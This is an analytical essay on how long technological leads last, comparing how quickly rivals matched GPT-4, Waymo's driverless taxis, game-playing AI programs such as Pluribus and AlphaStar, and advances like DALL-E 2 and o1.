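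The first public signs of comparable projects appeared in the spring of 2023. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was raising money for a model that would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Opus came out 11 months later. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, and it published Gemini Ultra's results seven months later. Mistral, a French start-up, was founded in April 2023 and released Mistral Large ten months later. Epoch's index puts that model five points below GPT-4, but Willison considered it in the same class.

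The projects may have started somewhat earlier, since companies seldom announce a project on its first day. Even so, seven to eleven months is most of GPT-4's lead. A well-funded laboratory probably needed about that long to get the chips, train a model of this size and prepare it for release, whether or not it knew OpenAI's methods. It would be surprising for four companies to catch up within the same four weeks if secret methods had been the main obstacle, but less so if they had all started at about the same time, after seeing what OpenAI had done.

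The short lead of GPT-4's successor supports this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when several rivals already had large projects under way. On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it after 38 days and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after 71. Meta trained Llama with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. That October, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reported that an annual industry review had found models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all level with GPT-4o. OpenAI was still ahead in reasoning, having just introduced o1, which it had trained with an unpublished method.

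## Driverless taxis and leads built on data and operating experience

Driverless taxis have taken every developer far longer than the year or so that a well-funded company needed to match GPT-4. Waymo, which began as a project inside Google in 2009, opened a paid driverless service to the general public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Its competitors included General Motors, Amazon, Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu, all of which had started work years earlier. Waymo's lead is therefore a good test of whether driving data and operating experience, which take years to build up, can keep a company ahead.

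### The test and who has passed it

Waymo was the first company to let the general public pay for rides on public roads with none of its staff in the car. It had carried a blind passenger through Austin in 2015 as a demonstration, in a car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that a few hundred selected customers had ridden without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, under nondisclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020, Waymo (2020) opened these rides to all users of its public service, and admitted new users over the following weeks. The service covered 50 square miles, and nobody could drive the cars remotely, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020).

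The table shows when other companies first offered such a service. Tesla's starting year is when it began selling cars it described as having the hardware for full self-driving.

| Company | Work began | First paid public rides without staff in the car | Years of work | Years after Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | Phoenix, October 2020 | 11 | – |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013 | San Francisco, June 2022 | 9 | 1.7 |
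| Baidu | 2013 | Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | Beijing, 2023 | 7 | About 3 |
| Zoox (Amazon) | 2014 | Las Vegas, September 2025 (free at first) | 11 | 4.9 |
| WeRide | 2017 | Abu Dhabi, by November 2025 | 8 | 5.1 at most |
| Tesla | 2016 | Austin, January 2026 | 9 | 5.3 |

By this test, Waymo's lead was only 20 months. If the driver's seat merely has to be empty, the lead was seven months, because in May 2021 Baidu began charging for rides in a Beijing park with an employee in the passenger seat.

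The years of work are more informative. Every company in the table needed seven to 11 years, whether it started early or late. Cruise and Baidu matched Waymo less than two years after its launch because they had already been working for seven years, so they can't have gained much from the news from Phoenix. The table also leaves out companies that gave up, such as Argo AI, a joint venture that Ford and Volkswagen closed in 2022 after six years.

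### The position in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals in scale. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. It does not publish its fleet sizes, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites Bloomberg estimates totaling more than 3,600 cars in the ten largest areas. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) points out that the same data show its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. A large service therefore isn't necessarily profitable.

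Tesla's driverless taxi service was tiny until recently. In June 2026 it had only about 20 cars running without staff, all in Austin (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and more than a million by 3 September. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this may include supervised driving. Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas by late November, and riders had seen 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

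Baidu is much closer to Waymo. Its taxis drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the second quarter. Pony.ai and WeRide each reported a little over 1,000 taxis around the start of 2026, though some may have had staff on board.

### What takes years to collect

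A driverless car must deal with events that are rare on any one trip but common across a large fleet. Waymo, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles every two or three weeks. A company driving 100,000 miles a week, roughly Tesla's unsupervised rate in August 2026, would encounter it about once every two years.

A company also needs many miles to show that its cars are safe. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per million miles, then

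probability of no serious crash in *m* million miles = e^(−*rm*)

Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. An average driver would therefore have an 84% chance of covering a million miles without one, so a clean record over that distance is very weak evidence of safety. The chance falls to 5% only after about 18 million miles. A rival that knows this calculation still has to drive the miles to show that its cars are safe.

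Simulation lets a company learn more from each mile it drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with trained operators behind the wheel. When an operator took over to avoid a possible collision, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in simulation, after the other driver cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. The distance was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor crashes, but severe crashes were too rare for such a comparison. A rival can copy this procedure from the paper, but not the recordings it depends on.

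Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Other companies can learn from a paper how to make such a map, but each must survey the streets itself. Surveying is probably a small obstacle for a rich company, given that Waymo could open in three cities on one day.

Remote assistance depends more on experience. Waymo's staff can advise a stuck car, but the car's software still does the driving. Zhou Guang, head of the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai, told Liu that a company has to work out which problems need an answer within seconds and which can wait minutes. Companies learn this mainly by running a service, although Zhou still ranked the quality of the driving software above skill in operations.

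Before removing the driver, a company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe enough for a particular area. Waymo has published the structure of its safety case, but the supporting test results apply only to Waymo's cars and software. A rival could copy the structure but would have to produce all the evidence for its own cars.

Rivals can't catch up by using public code either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. But nobody had spent billions preparing Autoware for a taxi service, so its poor performance could be due to too little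 data, too little engineering, or both.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earlier one, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles. The later one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reported an independent study in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The last two rows come from Waymo's website.

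| Driverless miles | Who made the comparison | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo | Any reported injury | 80% lower |
| 7.1 million | Waymo | Reported to police | 55% lower |
| 56.7 million | Waymo | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| About 50 million | IIHS | Serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| About 50 million | IIHS | Any injury | 81% lower |
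| 271.3 million | Waymo | Any reported injury | 82% lower |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies must report even trivial contacts, while people don't report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. These judgments involve some guesswork, but the team's figure for injuries is almost the same as Waymo's.

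The results for single cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures count different crashes. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the streets where its cars drive most, and the adjusted human rate for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The overall advantage is convincing, but its size depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison.

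No rival can yet show a similar record, because Waymo is the only company that publishes its nationwide driverless mileage. Without that figure for Cruise and Zoox, IIHS could count their crashes but not calculate their crash rates. Waymo's lead in proven safety therefore comes partly from publishing more data, and a competitor's cars could be equally safe without outsiders knowing.

### Permits and money

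The date of a company's first paid driverless ride is a poor guide to how well its cars drive, partly because permits strongly affected when companies could start charging. California separates driverless "pilots", which must be free, from "deployments", which may charge fares. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed an early period in San Francisco in which Waymo drove about a million miles, all as a pilot, while Cruise drove half a million as a pilot and a quarter of a million as a deployment. Cruise thus sold driverless rides in the city before Waymo did, although its cars crashed more often.

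In June 2026 Waymo had 577 registered taxis in Texas and Tesla had 42. Both companies faced the same state rules, so permits can't explain the gap. Liu reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was waiting for a better version of its driving software before adding many more.

Money alone was not enough to build a lasting driverless taxi service. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024. Money still matters because it pays for years of driving. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, supported Waymo for 11 years before it had a public driverless service, and few other owners were so patient. A long lead in this field may therefore reflect an owner's willingness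 to keep paying as much as the data the company has collected.

### Learning from customers' cars

Tesla is the best test of whether a rival can get the necessary experience in another way. Its customers had driven billions of miles with its supervised driving software before its taxis first ran without staff, far more than Waymo's cars had driven in total. Tesla also uses much less detailed maps than Waymo does, and its only sensors are cameras. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*.

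Tesla was not the first to launch driverless taxis, even though its customers' cars had driven more miles than Waymo's. Those cars probably also met more rare events, but a person was there to step in, so the miles could not show how the software would manage alone. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.1 million miles of supervised driving, against one per 0.7 million for American drivers generally. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that Teslas driven by hand would be a fairer comparison, because the general figure includes many older cars without modern safety equipment. Tesla's figure also measures the driver and the software together.

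Tesla's delay does not show that cameras are inadequate or that customer data is worthless. Its service has grown rapidly since the summer of 2026, and if that continues with a good safety record, Tesla will have used data from ordinary drivers in place of much of the equipment and mapping that Waymo uses. Developers are also moving from handwritten driving rules to large neural networks that learn to drive from examples. This could make some of Waymo's older engineering less valuable, and a company starting today might need fewer than seven years.

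### Whether Baidu had already caught up

Baidu's record is the strongest evidence against calling Waymo's lead a long one. Baidu began charging the public for rides without staff on board 22 months after Waymo did. By November 2026 it was also running driverless taxis commercially in Dubai and had doubled its fleet there, as 杨 reports. Expanding abroad would have been harder if Baidu had succeeded only because Chinese cities were lenient.

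Baidu never had Waymo's data. It collected its own on Chinese roads, in a project that was already seven years old when Waymo opened in Phoenix. Its success therefore supports the view that operating experience is necessary, but not the view that only one company can acquire it. Baidu's cars have driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 242 million miles), compared with 271 million miles for Waymo. These totals are not directly comparable, because Waymo's covers only driving with nobody at the wheel and Baidu's may include cars with safety staff. Nobody can tell whether Baidu's cars drive as safely as Waymo's without knowing the driverless share of Baidu's total and both companies' crash rates on comparable streets.

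## Game-playing results that few or no rivals tried to match

Several famous programs beat human champions at games, and no rival has publicly matched any of them at the same game. They include IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2; the poker program Pluribus; and Sony's racing program GT Sophy. Hardly anyone made an effort comparable to that of Waymo's competitors, who spent years and billions of dollars trying to catch up with it, so the lack of rival results is little evidence that these programs were hard to match.

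Outsiders can seldom observe rivals' lack of interest directly, but they can check whether anyone funded a project to match the result, whether outside programs could play the game, and whether a second success would have earned credit or money.

| Result | Known attempts at the same game | Access for outside programs | Reward for a second success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | None | Only with the producers' consent | Little publicity |
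| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, 2019 | None | Possible, but OpenAI had the owner's help | Little |
| Pluribus, six-player poker, 2019 | None published | Unrestricted | Little credit, but money for secret users |
| GT Sophy, Gran Turismo, 2022 | None | Only through Sony | Little |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, 2019 | At least three | Open game, closed official rankings | Some credit for using less computing power |
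| DeepNash, Stratego, 2022 | At least one | Unrestricted | High, because people were still better |

### Watson and GT Sophy

After Deep Blue, IBM chose *Jeopardy!* as its next public contest, an American quiz show whose clues often contain puns and indirect hints. In February 2011, IBM's Watson system played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. A core team of about 20 researchers had spent roughly four years on the system, which ran on 90 servers. Watson could press the buzzer faster than a person, so the margin overstates how well it answered questions.

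No other company has publicly entered a program on the show. A rival would have needed the producers' consent, and the publicity from being the second to win would hardly have justified four years of work. But researchers kept improving question-answering programs, because search engines and digital assistants needed them. In 2015 a program from American university researchers beat Jennings at quiz bowl, a similar game for school and college teams. Today's language models can answer a far wider range of questions than Watson could, though there is no clear date when rivals overtook it.

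The main obstacle to matching GT Sophy, Sony's AI for the racing game Gran Turismo, was access to the game. Gran Turismo is a realistic racing game made by a Sony subsidiary. In October 2021 a team of four GT Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52, and Sony published the result in *Nature* the following February. Training needed only roughly 20 PlayStation consoles and one GPU for a week or two, but other developers had no public way to connect a program to the game.

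In 2020 a group at the University of Zurich had beaten the best human lap times in Gran Turismo, without other cars on the track, but it was working with Sony. In 2023 the same laboratory built a drone that beat three champion pilots in real races. Sony was therefore not the only organisation that could build a superhuman racer, so the lack of a second GT Sophy is almost no evidence that one was hard to build.

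### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games the humans abandoned as wins, or 99.0% without those games. The program played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items.

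Training OpenAI Five took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 22 times as much as the final training of AlphaFold 2, and at its peak used 1,536 GPUs to update the network. Over ten months OpenAI changed the program and the game settings more than 20 times, each time transferring the old weights to the new version. Afterwards it trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch in the finished setup. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The published account could have spared a rival some of the same experiments, although the rival would not have had OpenAI's finished setup.

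No other company has publicly made a serious attempt at Dota 2. An attempt would have been expensive, and the result would have been hard to compare with OpenAI's, because a later program would have faced a different version of the game and different champions. Valve, which owns the game, keeps changing it. OpenAI had to move OpenAI Five to a new version eight days before it played OG, the world champions, and stopped training it nine days after the match.

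The nearest equivalent came from the Chinese company Tencent 19 months later. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that could play 40 heroes and beat top human players in *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent game in the same genre as Dota 2. Because the games differ, this does not count as a match, but it is good evidence that a large company could build such a program. Tencent also had more reason to build one for a game it sold than for one that belonged to Valve.

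### Pluribus

Poker is harder with six players than with two. In a two-player game, a program can aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A program that plays its side of the equilibrium will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. With six players, an equilibrium is even harder to compute and no longer gives that guarantee.

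Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus without relying on that guarantee. It first worked out a general strategy by playing against itself. During a real hand, it looked a few moves ahead and assumed that each player would then either follow the general strategy or lean towards folding, calling or raising. This kept the number of possibilities small enough for a machine with two processors and 128 GB of memory, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

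In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reported that the program Pluribus was stronger than top professionals. Pluribus had played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 15 who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. Facebook AI put its winnings at about $5 a hand if each chip was worth a dollar.

That figure is corrected for luck. *Playing the Player* (2025) objects that Pluribus lost money before the correction, and that the correction compares its play with an ideal version of itself. The first objection is a good reason for caution, but the second is weaker. The method estimates how much of each result came from lucky cards and subtracts it. Poor estimates make the score noisier but do not favour either side on average. The raw loss therefore shows that luck can outweigh skill even over 10,000 hands,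 but not that the professionals played better.

Computing costs can't have discouraged rivals. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the paper, quotes a cost of about $144 for computing the general strategy. Carnegie Mellon University gives the total as 12,400 hours of processor time, compared with around 15 million for Libratus, the team's two-player program of 2017. Anyone can write a poker program, and Brown and Sandholm planned to publish an outline of every step, though they withheld the code. Yet *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) found that poker programs were still almost exclusively for two players.

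In two-player poker, by contrast, separate groups had independently built Libratus and DeepStack (*SpinGPT*, 2025), and both programs beat professionals at around the same time. So the field could produce rival programs while the problem was open. After Pluribus, Brown said his team would "close the books on poker" because "this was the final milestone". Other researchers would have got little credit for passing the same milestone again.

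Some people may have secretly built programs as good as Pluribus to make money. Brown and Sandholm withheld its code because superhuman programs could seriously disrupt online poker, and anyone using one to win money there would have good reason to keep quiet. Businesses may also have comparable programs that they have never tested in public. Pluribus may therefore have had equals for years, and the lack of a published one is not good evidence that none exists.

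### AlphaStar's rivals

Several groups did try to match AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. Players of this game gather resources, build bases and command an army in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Each plays one of three "races", the Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had opened the game to AI researchers by releasing software to control it and records of human games.

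StarCraft is hard to learn by ordinary self-play because strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that only learns to beat its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar avoided this. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league that included its own earlier versions and "exploiters", programs built to find weaknesses in the main ones.

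In January 2019 DeepMind presented an early version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, that had beaten two professionals playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the final version that October. This version played all three races anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where it reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players. Unlike AlphaGo's result, this did not show that the program could reliably beat the very best players. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar's league of agents on 384 TPUs for 44 days, which The Register (2019) estimated would have cost an outside customer $3.2 million.

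The table compares this version with the three main efforts to match it.

| | AlphaStar | SCC | TStarBot-X | DI-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepMind | inspir.ai | Tencent | SenseTime |
| Date of the result | October 2019 | June 2020 | November 2020 | June 2022 |
| Races and maps in league training | Three races, four maps | One race, one map | One race, one map | – |
| Human games used | 971,000 | 105,034 | 309,571 | – |
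| Training time | 44 days | 58 days | 57 days | 5 weeks |
| Result against people | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 4–0 against two professionals | 11–1 against two Grandmasters | "Parity" with professionals |

A small Beijing company built SCC, starting at about the time of DeepMind's first announcement and without knowing all of AlphaStar's details. Wang and Peng were already demonstrating the program at a conference in 2019 (*SCC*, 2019). The full paper, *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), reports that it needed about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. The team reduced the computing needed partly by using a smaller network and partly by starting new exploiters from the current main program, so that they didn't have to relearn the game from the level of human imitation.

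In June 2020 SCC beat two Chinese professionals, known as TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. A system only as strong as its opponents would win all four games about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. SCC had lost some games in earlier tests, beating one Grandmaster only 3–2. About 17 months after AlphaStar's January 2019 version was announced, SCC came close to matching that version, which had also played one race on one map. It did not match the October 2019 version, because the company had trained it to play only Terran to save computing power.

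Tencent's experience is better evidence that AlphaStar's method was hard to use on a smaller budget. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first tried to rebuild DeepMind's league with 144 GPUs, which processed training data at a thirtieth of DeepMind's rate. In several attempts, the main program settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring other strategies. This was partly because Tencent's exploiters trained too slowly to start again from the human-imitation stage and quickly catch up with the main program, as DeepMind's could.

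The team let promising exploiters continue instead of starting again, trained others to specialise in particular strategies, and added a few handwritten rules, such as what to build after seeing enemy aircraft. These changes made the program competitive, though it was no longer a faithful copy of AlphaStar. Two lower-ranked opponents, who lost 24–0, specialised in other races and played Zerg only to match the program, so they suited the test less well than both Grandmasters, who were experienced Zerg players.

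DI-star is harder to judge because SenseTime (2022) gave no match scores when it announced that the program had reached parity with top professionals after 100 million training games. But the company released the program, so outsiders could test it.

None of these rivals could test their programs on the official Battle.net rankings, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. The SCC and TStarBot-X teams both lacked access, and Tencent's team explained that it would have needed permission from Blizzard, the game's owner. The groups had to invite players and arrange their own matches, so they could not have proved in the same way that a program was as good as AlphaStar. Computing power also limited the attempts, and no group is known to have used as much of it as DeepMind did on all three races.

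### Returning to Stratego

Stratego differs from the other games because DeepMind's program left an important goal unmet. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. A Stratego program therefore can't keep track of every possible arrangement the way poker programs can keep track of every hand an opponent might hold.

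DeepMind's answer was DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, presented in June 2022. It chose moves with a neural network and did not search ahead. To keep self-play from going round in circles, the developers adjusted the reward for each action:

adjusted reward = reward − η ln(*p*/*q*) + η ln(*p*′/*q*′)

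Here *p* is the probability that the program now gives its action, and *q* is the probability under a fixed reference strategy. *p*′ and *q*′ are the corresponding probabilities for the opponent's action, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. If η is 0.2 and the program raises an action's probability from 10% to 50%, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 5, or about 0.32. The adjustment draws both sides towards a stable pair of strategies, which becomes the next reference. In simple games, repeating this process provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

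DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games on the website Gravon and placed third among the site's Stratego players. It beat existing Stratego programs, which had played like human amateurs, in more than 97% of games. But it was not yet better than the strongest human players.

A mostly academic team went further in 2025 with a program called Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 games it played against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one, although Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and the program did not adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at that year's world championship.

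Ataraxos also learns by self-play. Early in training it makes large changes to its strategy, with a strong penalty for moving too far from random play. Both the changes and the penalty shrink as it improves. Unlike DeepNash, it searches before each move during games. A second network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out continuations for several of these predictions. It took about 1.3 seconds a move against Niemeijer.

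Training took 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days for the second network. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for the earlier industrial effort. The main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's, mostly because it needed only about 1/100 as many training examples. Processing each example also cost about a fifth as much. The two programs never played each other, but Ataraxos was almost certainly stronger, judging by their results against people.

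### What cheaper training implies

Ataraxos shows that matching a result can cost far less than achieving it first. If costs fell at even roughly the same rate for the untried games, a university could now afford some projects that once required a large company. A rough estimate for Dota 2 can be based on OpenAI's Rerun, which took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at a third of that speed the same arithmetic would take 11,000 GPU-hours, or about $22,000 at $2 an hour.

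The estimate leaves out the cost of running the game, which may now be the larger expense. The Ataraxos team wrote a Stratego simulator that could process about 10 million board positions a second on GPUs. Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so an outside group cannot easily rewrite the game to run faster. Han and colleagues report that OpenAI used 172,800 CPU cores. GT Sophy's developers had to use real PlayStations, which run the game only in real time. The 500-fold saving in Stratego is therefore a poor guide to the cost of matching OpenAI's Dota 2 program or GT Sophy, although learning from fewer games would help with both.

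Computing for Pluribus was already so cheap that lowering its cost further would hardly matter. A rival's main expenses would be skilled programmers and professionals to play against.

### Whether rivals expected to fail

If rivals did not try because they expected to fail, the lack of attempts could be a sign that the result was hard to match. Researchers are often this pessimistic before a breakthrough. Sandholm told Scientific American that he had never imagined programs would master six-player poker in his lifetime. After Pluribus, though, other researchers knew it was possible and had a description of how to do it.

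Poker and Stratego offer some evidence, though from only two games, against the objection that fear of failure decided what researchers tried. If it had, they should have preferred six-player poker, where a cheap method had already worked, to Stratego, where a rich laboratory had fallen short of the best humans. But the Ataraxos team chose Stratego, and no group published a match for Pluribus in poker. The more likely explanation is that being the first to beat the best Stratego players would earn far more credit than being the second to beat poker professionals.

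The objection is stronger for expensive games. A company may know that a result is possible and still doubt that it can achieve it on its own budget. A project is worth starting only if

chance of success × value of success > cost

Matching Pluribus would have cost little and had a fairly high chance of success, so the lack of public attempts suggests that researchers saw little value in a second success. Matching OpenAI Five would have cost a lot, and a group without thousands of GPUs might reasonably have feared failing as Tencent did in its first attempts at StarCraft. The largest companies had less reason to fear this. Tencent itself reported success in *Honor of Kings* in the same month as its StarCraft results, so its reason for not matching OpenAI Five was more likely a lack of interest in Dota 2 than a lack of ability.

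## Advances that rivals copied within months

Other advances did attract serious rivals, who caught up within months, sometimes knowing very little about how the original worked. Four examples are OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its reasoning model o1, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a proof that settled an old problem in computer science.

| Advance | Announced | Disclosed at the time | First match | Lead |
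|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | The method, but not the code or weights | Google's Imagen, May 2022 | 7 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Results and a bare outline of the method | DeepSeek-R1, January or May 2025 | 4 to 8.5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Results, with access for about 40 organisations | Probably GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Proof of VP ≠ VNP | November 2026 | The whole proof | OpenAI's own proof | Less than a day |

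### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. It relied on diffusion, a technique that AlphaFold 3 later used to predict the positions of atoms. OpenAI published a paper on the method but did not release the code or weights, and it gradually admitted users from a waiting list.

Google presented Imagen 47 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Google reported a score of 7.3 for Imagen and 10.4 for DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. People who compared the two programs' pictures also preferred Imagen's, although Google had chosen the descriptions used to generate them. Outsiders could not check these results, because Google did not let the public use Imagen. Seven weeks is hardly enough time to design, train and test such a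 system, so Google had almost certainly started before OpenAI's announcement.

Stable Diffusion came out on 22 August, four and a half months after DALL-E 2, and anyone could download its weights. The start-up Stability AI paid for the training, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $600,000. Training was cheap because the model works on compressed pictures. A picture of 512 × 512 points in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers, but the main network removes noise from a grid of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. A separate network then expands the result to full size.

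When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion's developers already had affordable computing, a free collection of captioned images for training, and a method that its designers had published in December 2021. Stable Diffusion did not match DALL-E 2 on every test, because it followed complicated descriptions less reliably.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

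The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with open weights and a paper on the method. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, mostly for being right. The training then uses

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

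Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. As long as a program can check the final answer, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to imitate. DeepSeek published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

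DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in an American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the full version of o1 from December 2024. On hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. R1 compared less well with OpenAI's models on broader tests. On Epoch's index, it equalled only the smaller o1-mini. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that R1 started 12.1 points behind on their set of reasoning benchmarks. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview was released.

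Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. The R1 figure is better founded. Training DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which DeepSeek made R1, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI, more than 80% of R1's total. DeepSeek had therefore already done most of the computation when it added reasoning, and other companies with good language models were in the same position.

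### Knowing that it can be done

An announcement can help rivals even if it doesn't explain how the advance was made. In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. Ho's examples in AI are RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, and the reasoning models that followed o1.

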